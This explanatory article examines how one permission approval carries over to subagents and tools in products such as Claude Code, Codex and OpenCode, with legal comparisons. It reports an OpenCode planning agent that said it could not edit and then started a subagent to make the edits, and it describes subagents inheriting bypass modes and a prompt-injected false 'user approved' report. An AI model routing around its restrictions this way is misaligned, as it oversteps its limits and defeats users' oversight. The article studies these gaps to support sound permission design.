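# What one approval covers: permission prompts and inherited consent in nested AI agents

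## How does one approval come to cover many actions?

An AI agent is a system that joins a large language model to ordinary software so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Michael and Roesner's (2026) survey of permission systems, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, defines agents by their use of external tools. A tool is a single operation the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or charging a card. Because these operations have effects outside the conversation, most agents ask the user to allow or refuse some of them before acting. That request is a permission prompt, and the user's yes is an approval.

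An agent usually takes many more actions than its user approves. The user states a goal, and the agent works out the steps as it goes. It may start other agents to help, and their tools may call further services. The result can look right even if one of the steps went beyond what the user agreed to.

### Tools and subagents

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs and services. Anthropic's announcement *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's developer kits.

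Under MCP, a program called a server offers a set of tools. Each tool has a name and a schema of the inputs it expects, usually with a description in plain language. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool with one input, a location. The agent sends the tool's name and "New York", and the server returns the temperature and conditions. The model chooses which tools to call based on the context and the user's prompts.

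The user talks to an application that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls the host, and the agent running in it is the host agent. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorization decisions. The host also keeps the full conversation. A server should get only the context it needs, and it should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the user's privacy, but it also leaves a tool with little information to check a request against.

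A host agent can hand part of its work to a subagent, a separate agent with its own context and instructions. The agent that starts a subagent is its parent. In Anthropic's developer kit, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation and learns its task only from a message the parent writes. A variant called a fork starts with a copy of the conversation so far. The parent receives only the subagent's final message and may shorten it before the user reads it.

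The model decides when to start subagents and how many, and a subagent can start its own, so "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents". Developers can cap the depth of the tree, the number of agents running at once and the total spend. The spending cap counts only the cost of running the models, so a five-dollar limit does not stop an agent from buying a five-hundred-dollar plane ticket.

### What a user can answer

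A prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the usual form. It describes the action ("Run the test suite"), gives the exact command, `npm test`, and offers four answers:

- yes;
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`;
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a model reviews later actions in the user's place;
- no.

A plain yes covers one command. Answering "don't ask again" saves a rule that also applies to future sessions in the same code repository. If the command combines several others, one such answer can save up to five rules. For file edits, the equivalent approval lasts only until the session ends. Users can also write their own rules to allow, ask about or deny a class of actions, and a deny rule overrides the other two.

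Other products set different limits on what one approval covers. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that the code editor VS Code lets the user allow an action once, for the session or always. Approving a command prefix covers the same command with other arguments. Approving a web address covers the host shown but not its subdomains, while approving a file can extend to the whole repository around it if the prompt offers that option. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's approval card may let the user deny, allow once, allow future low-risk actions from the same account or, for some accounts, always allow. OpenAI lists purchases among the actions that may need additional review.

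A user can also approve a boundary instead of individual actions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs its commands in a sandbox that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex works inside those limits without asking, and that programs it starts, such as package managers and test runners, inherit them. One choice at the start of a session can therefore cover any number of commands.

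When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's agent mode in early summer 2026, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser it controls, and the agent opened Gmail there without asking. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allows such designs because it only recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and it doesn't mandate any particular form of user interaction.

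One approval can reasonably cover several actions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that several tool calls may carry out a single decision, so a new call needs no new approval if it stays within that decision's scope. However, it is hard to determine what that scope is.

### Authority, grant, permission and approval

Suppose a user asks a host agent to book a trip to Lisbon for at most €900. The agent shows one prompt asking for permission to book, and the user approves. The host agent then starts a flight subagent and a hotel subagent. Each calls a booking tool, and the tool calls a payment service, which charges the user's card.

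Everyday speech would use "permission" for almost everything in this story. Zhou and Zhang separate four ideas, which the table applies to the trip.

| Term | Meaning | In the Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | All that someone may access and bring about | The user may spend up to the card's limit, on anything |
| Grant | The part of that authority which the user delegates for a task, under stated conditions | Spending at most €900 on a trip to Lisbon |
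| Permission | One specific operation or kind of access that the policy allows | Charging €410 for a particular flight |
| Approval | An explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens a grant | The user's yes to the prompt |

The user approves once, but the resulting grant lasts and can cover many operations. If the cheapest trip costs €950, the agent's grant does not cover it, even though the user's card can pay for it and the user has every right to buy it. The agent has to ask again, and a second approval would widen the grant. Other people can also narrow the grant. On a business trip, the employer's travel policy binds the agent even where the user would say yes.

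Writing a limit into a request also does not enforce it. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the program enforces permission rules, while instructions in the user's prompt only shape what the model tries to do. In an agent built this way, "at most €900" is an instruction. The models may follow it, but nothing prevents a €950 charge unless software stores the limit and checks the price against it.

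Having a tool available also doesn't mean the agent is authorized to use it. The booking tool may be in the agent's list because the user installed it months ago for a different trip. For financial transactions such as trades, OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* separates installing the plugin, authorizing the account, confirming the transaction and executing it. Each trade needs its own confirmation, even if the user has saved a permission for the app. The same page warns that changing an app's permission setting only changes when ChatGPT asks for approval, so switching to "Always ask" does not reduce the app's access.

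How the agent does a task also matters, because different methods can need different permissions. One flight subagent might book directly with the airline, while another might use an agency that requires a copy of the user's passport. Both bookings could cost less than €900, but the second sends a sensitive document to another company, which the user may never have agreed to. In Zhou and Zhang's notation, the agent should look for an adequate plan π such that A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set available under the current grant. This means the grant already contains every permission the plan needs. If the agent finds no such plan, it can ask for a specific extension or propose a more modest result.

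### Down the chain to Lisbon

Zhou and Zhang argue that a workflow needs a separate authorization decision at each trust boundary, the point where data or control passes to another party. In their example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records. Reading a record requires access to the source, sending it to a hosted processing service requires permission to disclose it, and giving the draft to a reviewing agent requires authority to share it. Delivering the report must satisfy conditions on content and recipient. Permission at one of these boundaries does not establish permission at the next. But a separate decision does not always require a separate prompt, because software can check an action against an existing grant if the grant's terms have reached the place where the check happens. In the Lisbon example, the terms may not reach that place.

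The host agent has everything the user wrote, including the price limit and any earlier remark about night flights. The one prompt appears here.

Next the host agent writes a task for each subagent. If the flight subagent's task is only "book a return flight to Lisbon", the limit is missing, and the subagent has no earlier conversation to find it in. If the host agent copies the limit into both tasks, each subagent may spend €900, so the trip may cost €1,800 even though both follow their instructions. Zhou and Zhang describe the same fault in an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. The host agent could split the money in advance, with €500 for the flight and €400 for the hotel. That keeps the total within €900, but it rules out a €520 flight even if the hotel costs only €300.

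Usually no prompt appears when the host agent starts subagents, because the model makes that decision alone. Some systems can add one. Claude Code's rules, for instance, let a user require a prompt before certain subagents start.

The subagent then calls the booking tool with named inputs, such as the flight number, the date and the passenger's name. The call includes the €900 limit only if the tool's designer provided an input for a maximum price and the subagent fills it in. The server may also require an access token, a credential that shows what its holder may do, but a token that permits "bookings" in general contains nothing about Lisbon or the budget.

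A second prompt would make sense here, since the airline and price are now definite and the purchase may be hard to undo. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the tool's inputs before sending them. But this is only a recommendation, and a standing rule or a permissive mode can remove the prompt. In the example, the host application treats the user's first approval as enough, and the subagents act on it. This is consent inheritance, in which a subagent or tool uses an approval that the user gave further up the chain.

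The last call goes from the booking tool to the payment service, between two companies' servers, and the host agent takes no part in it. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes how MCP can still pass a question from here back up to the user. For payments, the server replies to the tool call with a web address instead of a result. The host application shows the user the site's address and asks for consent to open it, and the user enters the card details on that site, where the agent cannot access them. This consent covers opening the page but not the payment itself, and the application receives no direct notice of whether the payment went through.

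A server may ask in this way, but the protocol does not require it to ask before every purchase. The specification also describes servers that store the credentials from a first visit and use them for later requests. Once the user has entered a card for the flight, the hotel booking could go through without asking the user again. The payment service receives an amount, a merchant and a card. If it has no access to the user's request, it can accept a €1,200 hotel charge as readily as one for €300.

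Information also gets lost on the way back. Each subagent returns a final message, and the host agent may condense the two messages into "your trip is booked". The user learns that the hotel gives no refunds only if a subagent reports it and the host agent passes it on.

The single yes at the top leaves several things unsettled:

- What did the user authorize? It could be a complete trip for €900 in total, or whatever bookings the agent judges useful, perhaps with travel insurance and a non-refundable room.
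- Who may use the approval? The user dealt with the host agent and may not know that the subagents exist, let alone which payment company stands behind the booking tool.
- How long does it last? Zhou and Zhang note that a subagent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan, and that a retry after a timeout can buy a second item if the first purchase went through unnoticed. Withdrawing the grant blocks the retry, but it does not cancel a request that the service has already received.
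- Who can check? The host agent has the user's words but does not see the charge. The payment service sees the charge and has none of the words.

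## What does an approval authorize, and does it extend to helpers?

In the Lisbon example, the user approved a prompt that mentioned only booking. There are at least three ways to interpret that approval. It could cover only the action the prompt described, whatever the trip requires, or, more protectively, only consequences the user could foresee when answering. The table applies each interpretation to five things the agents might do.

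| Action | Literal action | Stated purpose | Foreseeable consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the airline's ticket conditions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Register the user on the airline's website, which sells only to registered customers | No | Yes | No |
| Move a work meeting that clashes with the only affordable flight | No | Yes | No |
| Add travel insurance for €40 | No | No | Yes |
| Book a hotel room for €1,200 | Yes | No | No |

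The literal reading is the easiest for software to apply, because a program can compare a proposed action with the approved one. But it excludes the ticket conditions, although nobody can buy the ticket without accepting them. It also allows the €1,200 room, because the price limit was in the user's request but not in the prompt. Even an exact command can have an uncertain effect. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project's files define, so an agent that edits those files can change what the approved command does.

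Reading the approval by its purpose fixes both mistakes, but a goal can justify many actions along the way. Moving the work meeting helps the user get to Lisbon, but many users would still want the agent to ask first. Sending a passport copy to a cheap travel agency raises the same problem. The agent may read on the agency's website that a copy is necessary, but Zhou and Zhang point out that information can influence a decision without authorizing a disclosure.

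Limiting an approval to what the user could foresee protects the user's meeting and passport, but it also rules out harmless surprises, such as the registration on the airline's website. People also foresee many things they have not agreed to. Anyone who has booked a flight online can predict an offer of travel insurance. A user who knows that agents make mistakes can even foresee a €1,200 hotel charge, so under this test a general warning about mistakes would widen every approval.

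### How agency law reads an instruction

Courts dealt with loose instructions to helpers long before software existed. In US law, a person who has someone else act on their behalf and under their control is a principal, and the helper is an agent. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency. Courts often cite the Restatement, though it is not a statute.

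Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), gives an agent actual authority for acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and for "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The scope of that authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands when it decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent must interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context.

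In the casebook's examples, an agent who must drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, and an agent hired to buy first-edition books may sign a purchase agreement. But suppose the bookseller is an old enemy of the principal and adds a clause that sends claims over school bullying to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The agent has no authority to agree to that clause, because those claims have nothing to do with buying books.

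An agent authorized to make a purchase can bind the principal to an arbitration clause that comes with it. In a case described by the American Law Institute, homeowners had authorized roofers to buy and install shingles. The manufacturer, Tamko, had printed its terms, including an arbitration clause, on the packaging, which the roofers opened. A federal appeals court bound the homeowners to those terms, which they may never have read, because it held that accepting them was incidental to the roofers' authority and that the roofers' notice of them counted as the homeowners' own.

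If a human travel agent were booking the Lisbon trip, the approval would, under this test, cover the ticket conditions and probably the registration. It would exclude the €1,200 room, because the agent knew the budget. It would very likely exclude moving the meeting too. Insurance is a closer call, and an agent who knew that the client always buys it would have a better case for adding it. An earlier remark against night flights would narrow the agent's authority even if the client didn't repeat it when giving approval.

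Under the legal test, authority therefore depends on the instruction's words, purpose and context together. It is assessed when the agent acts, whereas the foreseeability reading depends on what was foreseeable at the time of approval. The timing matters when circumstances change in between. Under section 3.09, authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the client was travelling to a conference and the agent learns that the organizers have cancelled it, the earlier approval may no longer be enough, even though the client hasn't withdrawn it.

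A principal may also have to pay for a purchase they did not authorize. Under the rule on apparent authority in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent without actual authority can still bind the principal if the seller reasonably believes that the agent may act and that belief goes back to something the principal said or did. A private limit of €900 determines what the agent may properly do, but a hotel that had no way of knowing about the limit might still be able to claim its €1,200.

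### Appointing a subagent

Section 3.15 of the Restatement also covers helpers who use helpers. It defines a subagent as a person an agent appoints to do work the agent agreed to do for the principal. The agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and it is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

An approval can implicitly extend to helpers it doesn't name, but it doesn't do so automatically. A client who asks a large travel agency for a complete trip can expect one employee to handle the flight and another the hotel. A client who gives medical records to one trusted assistant has less reason to expect that the assistant will pass them on.

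Appointing a helper doesn't expand an agent's authority either. Section 8.09 requires agents to stay within their actual authority, so an agent with €900 to spend cannot properly instruct a helper to spend €1,200. If the agent forgets to mention the budget, a helper told only to "book a return flight to Lisbon" might reasonably think a €950 ticket acceptable. Even then, the client can hold the agent responsible for giving incomplete instructions.

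Neither an AI agent nor a subagent it starts can be an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act for the principal and takes on duties of loyalty and obedience. If the host agent drops the budget from a task, section 3.15 gives the user no claim against the host agent. Any claim would have to be against a person or a company, such as the software's supplier, and would depend on contracts and other law.

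Several parts of the subagency rule still work as design requirements. Software can require authority to start a subagent, pass the parent's limits down with the task, and send doubtful cases back to the user. Responsibility is harder to carry over. A person who delegates carelessly is legally responsible for the result, and so has a reason to brief the helper properly. A host agent faces no such consequence, so its supplier has to build in the checks, and some company has to accept liability when they fail.

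### Personal data and sub-processors

Booking a trip also means handing over names, dates of birth and sometimes passport copies. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of this data. Where an organization relies on a person's consent, Article 4 requires that consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Specific consent relates to particular purposes, and informed consent requires the person to know at least which organization is responsible for the data and what it intends to do with them. A yes to "book a trip" would hardly meet that standard for a passport copy sent to an agency the user has never heard of.

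Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. An airline, for example, can use a passenger's name because it needs the name to perform the contract of carriage. A disclosure can therefore be lawful without consent. Clicking on a permission prompt also doesn't necessarily count as consent in the GDPR's sense.

The closest thing in the GDPR to consent inheritance is Article 28. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor that wants to bring in another processor, usually called a sub-processor, needs the controller's prior written authorisation. This can take two forms:

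- With a specific authorisation, the controller approves a particular sub-processor.
- With a general authorisation, the controller agrees in advance to the use of sub-processors. The processor must then announce any addition or replacement, so that the controller has a chance to object.

In both cases, the processor must impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor by contract. If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller.

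If the Lisbon trip is a business trip and the employer supplies the AI agent, the employer would typically be the controller and the company running the agent its processor. That company needs the employer's authorisation to send traveller data to an outside firm for processing. But it could start a hundred subagents on its own computers without adding a sub-processor, because Article 28 applies to organisations, not running programs. The airline and the hotel usually fall outside the article too, because they decide for themselves how to use travellers' data and are therefore controllers.

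General authorisation is a useful model for AI agents because the user doesn't have to approve every subagent individually or give the agent unlimited permission to add them. A user could approve certain kinds of subagent in advance, be told about new ones and object to them. Article 28's method of copying duties does not transfer well to budgets, though. The same duty of confidentiality can bind ten companies at once, but subagents that share a budget use it up, so software has to divide it between them or track what they spend.

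The other difficulty is that the controller gives the authorisation, and the controller is typically an organization that can negotiate a contract. The traveller whose passport is being copied has no veto under Article 28. The traveller's privacy notice may name only categories of recipients, and a traveller who wants to know which companies received the data generally has to ask the controller. A consumer is in a similar position if a permission prompt mentions "travel partners" without naming any.

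### Can one yes last through a long task?

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) think that agents undermine this whole way of handling consent. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop with thirty experts in Valencia, they argue that existing models treat consent as a single event in which a person agrees to an action, the service performs it, and the consent is used up. But an agent's task can branch into many smaller actions, some of which fail and lead to new attempts with other companies.

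One example from the workshop is a restaurant reservation. The agent gives the user's address to one provider, the booking fails, and the agent books a table elsewhere. The first provider still has the address. The participants also worried that another agent might carry on after the user withdraws consent, and that the user might later understand the same permission differently. These concerns come from structured discussion among experts, so they show how consent can fail but not how often it does.

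The reply is that people routinely give broad consent in advance, and would get little help if they could not. A client lets an accountant deal with the tax office for a year, and a homeowner lets a builder choose the screws. Delegation saves effort because the person does not have to consider each step. The GDPR itself makes some room for this in its recitals, under which people may consent to certain areas of scientific research when researchers cannot fully identify the purpose at the outset.

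Jenkins and colleagues do not recommend a prompt for every decision, because they expect people to learn to click without reading, as they did with cookie banners. They suggest that an agent could learn what the user wants and ask only when it leaves the expected path. For highly sensitive decisions, the user might have to authenticate, or fixed code might block the action until the user agrees. They leave open where the threshold for asking should be.

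Agency law gives some guidance on how broad an advance consent can be. An agent normally may not take a benefit from a third party for work done on the principal's behalf, but Section 8.06 of the Restatement lets the principal consent to it. The consent can cover one transaction, or a specified type of transaction that both sides could expect in the ordinary course of the work. The agent must act in good faith and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. Under this rule, a traveller could agree in advance that the booking service earns commissions from hotels, but a yes to "book a hotel" would not cover commissions that nobody had mentioned.

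By the same standard, "Find us a table nearby tonight" can reasonably cover giving a name and phone number to several restaurants in turn. It doesn't cover giving a home address, which a restaurant doesn't need to hold a table. The agent's fault was in what it disclosed, and a single consent given in advance, with a sensible limit, would have prevented it.

Advance consent is harder to apply to totals. Giving a phone number to one restaurant is trivial, but an agent that tries forty has spread it widely, even though each disclosure fits the instruction. Someone has to keep a running total, as with the travel budget. The user's approval also doesn't settle the question for everyone involved. If the Lisbon trip is for two, the companion may not want the agent to have their passport. Jenkins and colleagues note that agents acting for several people will need some form of group consent, and that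 bystanders may have had no say.

### When the service does not agree

Even a clear approval comes only from the user. The agent acts on somebody else's website, and the owner may not want it there. In Zhou and Zhang's account of access control, resource owners set their own constraints on what an agent may do. A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has tested how far US law enforces such constraints.

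Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued, alleging that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that its use violated Amazon's terms. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Both laws concern access to a computer without permission, and the customers had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts.

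On March 9, 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary ban while the case continues. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. The judge relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which Facebook had shut out an outside company even though Facebook's users had given that company permission. On this view, the customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. The ban was on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

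On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision, holding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, which the user's computer carries out on Amazon's site. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed the site.

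According to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". It was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users of AI agents to criminal liability.

This is a narrow victory for user consent. The court decided who had accessed the computers, based on the evidence available early in the case. It did not hold that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. Cooley notes that the answer could change if an AI company exercised more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the website directly. An agent that works in a remote browser, like the one in ChatGPT's agent mode, may therefore be in a weaker position than one running on the user's laptop. The court also left contract and tort claims open and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's ability to regulate its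 users' access through its terms of service.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. On September 10, the court turned down Amazon's latest attempt, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands.

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21. It had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. After the block, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated conditions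 "to which our customers have agreed".

If the customer is the one who accesses the site, as that wording suggests, the customer may also be the one who breaks its rules. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the blog's owner, Eric Goldman, asks what the ruling means for users if Perplexity is not liable. Goldman sees a conflict. Amazon stated its wishes clearly, and websites need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but if every site can create legal barriers through its terms, ordinary people may take on serious liability without knowing it. A user who approves a purchase through an agent could be breaking terms they accepted years earlier, when they opened the account.

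## What do current products pass down to a subagent?

When a subagent starts, a program has to determine what the subagent may do, and vendors have written different rules for this. By default, software does not guarantee the limit set by agency law, under which a human agent cannot give a helper more authority than the client gave the agent.

Most products start from two sets of permissions. One set, P, is what the parent agent may do. The other, D, comes from the subagent's definition, a file that contains its name and instructions and sometimes its own permissions. Suppose the parent may read and edit files, while the definition lets the subagent read files and run shell commands. A product could combine the two sets in any of these ways:

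- The subagent copies P, so it may read and edit.
- D replaces P, so the subagent may read and run commands, although its parent may not run any.
- The subagent gets only what both sets contain, P ∩ D, so it may only read.

Only the intersection of the parent's permissions and those in the subagent's definition ensures that the subagent never exceeds either. Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Deep Agents each depart from it in at least one case.

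### Claude Code

In Claude Code, a subagent gets the main conversation's tools unless its definition lists fewer. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes two filters that then remove some of them. One removes a few tools from every ordinary subagent, including the tool for asking the user a question. Under these rules, the flight subagent in the Lisbon trip could trigger a permission prompt but could not ask the user what the budget was.

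The other filter removes some built-in tools from subagents that run in the background, as most do. It leaves them file editing, shell commands and every MCP tool. If the host agent can send email or book flights through MCP, a background subagent normally can too. Neither filter applies to a fork of the conversation, which keeps exactly the same tools as its parent.

A definition can also give a subagent tools that its parent lacks, by connecting it to an MCP server that the main conversation cannot use. Anthropic suggests this as a way to keep long tool descriptions out of the main conversation. Since version 2.1.238, if the definition came with a project, Claude Code connects the server only after the user has trusted the folder.

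The rules for permission modes are more complicated. In default mode, Claude Code asks before sensitive actions. Accept-edits mode allows file edits inside the project without asking, auto mode lets a model review actions, and bypass mode skips nearly all prompts. Plan mode is for reading and planning before any edits. A subagent's definition can request a mode, but the main conversation's mode determines whether the request has any effect.

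| Main conversation's mode | Subagent defined with plan mode runs in | Subagent defined with accept-edits mode runs in |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Bypass | Bypass |
| Auto | Auto | Auto |
| Accept edits | Accept edits | Accept edits |
| Plan | Plan | Plan |
| Default | Plan | Accept edits |

Plan mode applies to subagents because otherwise the host agent could bypass the user's review of the plan by handing the edits to a subagent. The other rules in the table are less protective. In a session that accepts edits, Claude Code ignores a subagent definition that sets plan mode. In default mode, a definition can let a subagent edit files without asking, even though the host agent must ask. The user may not have made that choice, because teams often share definitions along with their code.

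Since version 2.1.267, a subagent's definition cannot turn on bypass mode by itself. But a subagent still inherits bypass mode from the main conversation, and Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that subagents may be less constrained in their behavior than the main agent. A few especially dangerous actions still need approval in every mode.

Anyone who wants to keep a subagent from editing files should therefore restrict its tools rather than rely on its mode. Deny rules also work, because they apply to subagents and hold in every permission mode.

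When a background subagent in Claude Code needs approval, the prompt appears in the user's main session and names the subagent. The user can refuse that one action without stopping the subagent. But if the user chooses a lasting answer, such as permission for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the main conversation. For example, if a testing subagent asks to install packages and the user allows this for the session, the host agent and the other subagents may install packages too.

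A subagent's report does not pass approvals up to the host agent, though. Claude Code adds a header to the report stating that any approval mentioned there is the subagent's own wording and carries no authority from the user. If a web page tricks a subagent into reporting "the user has approved the payment", the host agent at least has a warning not to believe it. The header is only text for the model to read, but any action that follows still has to pass the session's ordinary permission checks.

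### Codex

Codex relies more on its sandbox, which subagents inherit by default. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of June 2026 a subagent's definition could set its own sandbox and tool servers, and anything the definition omitted came from the parent session.

However, Codex reapplies the choices the user has made during the session, even if the subagent's definition sets different defaults. Suppose a user has defined a reviewer that may only read files. In an ordinary session, the reviewer keeps that limit. But if the user has switched to the option nicknamed `--yolo`, which turns off both the sandbox and the prompts, the reviewer starts without either. Conversely, switching the session to read-only restricts a subagent whose definition allows edits.

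This rule makes sense because a user's latest choice is usually better evidence of what they want than a file written months ago. But a user who loosens the session's permissions so the host agent can finish a job may have forgotten about the reviewer, and may still want it to be read-only.

OpenAI's documentation doesn't make clear how saved command rules reach subagents. In a public copy of what appears to be the Codex code, a change titled *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default* would share the parent's rules with ordinary subagents. A test in the same code checks that a special subagent called the guardian doesn't receive those rules.

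A Codex prompt shows which agent's thread it came from, and the user can open that thread before answering, since they may not have seen any of the subagent's work. If nobody can answer, as in an automated run, the action fails and Codex returns the error to the parent agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes a setting that turns prompts off but keeps the sandbox, and another that sends eligible requests to an automated reviewer.

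Users of Codex are also more likely to know that subagents exist. According to the June 2026 documentation, Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks, and by default those subagents cannot start their own. In Claude Code, the model decides when to start subagents. By default, they can be nested up to three layers below the main conversation, with up to twenty running at once.

### Deep Agents and OpenCode

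In Deep Agents, LangChain's toolkit for building agents, a subagent inherits its parent's permission rules by default. If the developer writes any rules for the subagent, they replace the parent's rules entirely. Each subagent can also have its own list of tools, which the toolkit doesn't compare with the parent's.

A developer who adds one restriction to a subagent can unintentionally remove another. Suppose the parent's rules forbid changes to a folder of contracts, and the developer gives a subagent a single rule that forbids access to the payroll folder. The subagent loses the protection for the contracts. To keep it, the developer has to repeat the parent's rule in the subagent's definition and update both copies whenever the rule changes.

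OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, takes a similar approach. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, a custom subagent uses its own permissions, "not a subset of its parent's permissions". The user's general rules still apply to it, but its own rules override them when both match, because OpenCode follows the last matching rule and puts an agent's own rules at the end.

An OpenCode user might have a general rule that denies `git push`, the command that publishes code to a shared server. If a subagent's definition allows all shell commands, that later rule overrides the denial, and the subagent may publish. In Claude Code, the user's deny rule would win. OpenCode has a separate mechanism, called a policy, for limits that no agent may override. A policy runs after all the rules and can only deny actions they allowed.

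The table compares the three coding agents. Deep Agents is a toolkit, so details such as who sees a prompt depend largely on the application a developer builds with it.

| | Claude Code (November 2026) | Codex (June 2026) | OpenCode (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The parent's, with some removed; a definition can restrict them or add more | The parent session's tool servers, unless the definition sets others | Whatever the subagent's own rules and the general rules allow |
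| Permission mode | The parent's, except that a definition can choose another if the parent is in default mode | The user's live choices, even against the definition | No separate mode; planning is an agent with its own rules |
| Saved rules | Apply across the session; a deny rule wins | Probably the parent's command rules | Apply across the project; saved approvals cannot override a deny rule |
| Sandbox | The same as the session's | The parent's, unless the definition sets another and the user has made no live choice | Not part of the permission rules; folders outside the project are open by default |
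| Who sees a subagent's prompt | The user, with the subagent's name | The user, with a label for the thread | Whoever uses the connected client program |
| If nobody can answer | Claude Code refuses, unless a rule or the developer's code approves | The action fails and the parent receives an error | The client program decides; deny rules still hold |

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, comes closer to a fixed limit for subagents. Its *Tool policy* explains that a subagent first gets the policy of its parent or of the agent it runs as. OpenClaw then removes certain tools from every subagent, including those for sending messages and scheduling later work. An ordinary allow rule can't restore them, and OpenClaw recalculates the restriction every turn, so it still applies to a subagent that resumes after a pause. This protects the user from a particular list of actions, but it doesn't pass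 down a limit such as €900.

### Subagents with too much access

A dynamic workflow in Claude Code is a script that the model writes and that can start hundreds of subagents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* suggests using one for jobs such as moving 500 files to a new format. In June 2026, Anthropic promised that these subagents would always run in accept-edits mode, whatever mode the user's session was in. A user in bypass mode could therefore expect a prompt before a workflow subagent ran a shell command that no rule allowed.

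PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* reported that in version 2.1.168, subagents instead took on the session's own mode, including auto and bypass. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI suppliers, warned that the subagents could run untrusted commands or send data over the network, though it did not report an incident.

Anthropic has since rewritten the documentation. Workflow subagents now follow the same mode rules as other subagents, so in a bypass session they run in bypass mode, as PromptArmor observed. The documentation no longer contradicts the behaviour, but users who wanted the original restriction do not get it. The new rule is stricter for people in default mode, because the old one let workflow subagents edit files without asking even if the session required a prompt for each edit.

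In auto mode, Claude Code asks for approval only before the first workflow. It saves any yes in the user's settings and starts later workflows without asking. The user can read the first script before approving it, but that approval also covers scripts the model has not written yet. In default and accept-edits modes, Claude Code asks before each run and offers "don't ask again" only for a named workflow in one project.

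OpenCode had a more direct failure. Its planning agent was supposed to read files without changing them, but it could start a subagent whose own default permissions allowed edits. In a session that a user published with a bug report around the start of 2026, the model wrote that it could not make edits itself, then started a subagent to make them.

The user had pushed the model to demonstrate the problem, so the published session does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. But the user had first noticed it by accident, when the model treated a message from before the switch to planning as approval for the edits, even though the switch was meant to pause them.

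By the middle of May 2026, OpenCode's developers had merged a fix that passed a parent agent's deny rules down to its subagents. OrShmuel22's *fix(task): subagent explicit edit:allow overrides parent edit:deny* (2026) explains that this fix went too far, because subagents inherited every restriction on their parents. A second fix narrowed the inheritance to rules about editing, but this still caused a problem for some users, who had set up a coordinating agent that could not edit files and a subagent whose only purpose was to edit them. The subagent inherited the coordinator's restriction and lost its editing tool.

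OrShmuel22 proposed that a subagent whose definition explicitly permits editing should be able to edit even when its parent is banned from doing so. Subagents without that explicit permission would still inherit the ban, so the built-in ones could not edit during planning. The proposal was still open in late May.

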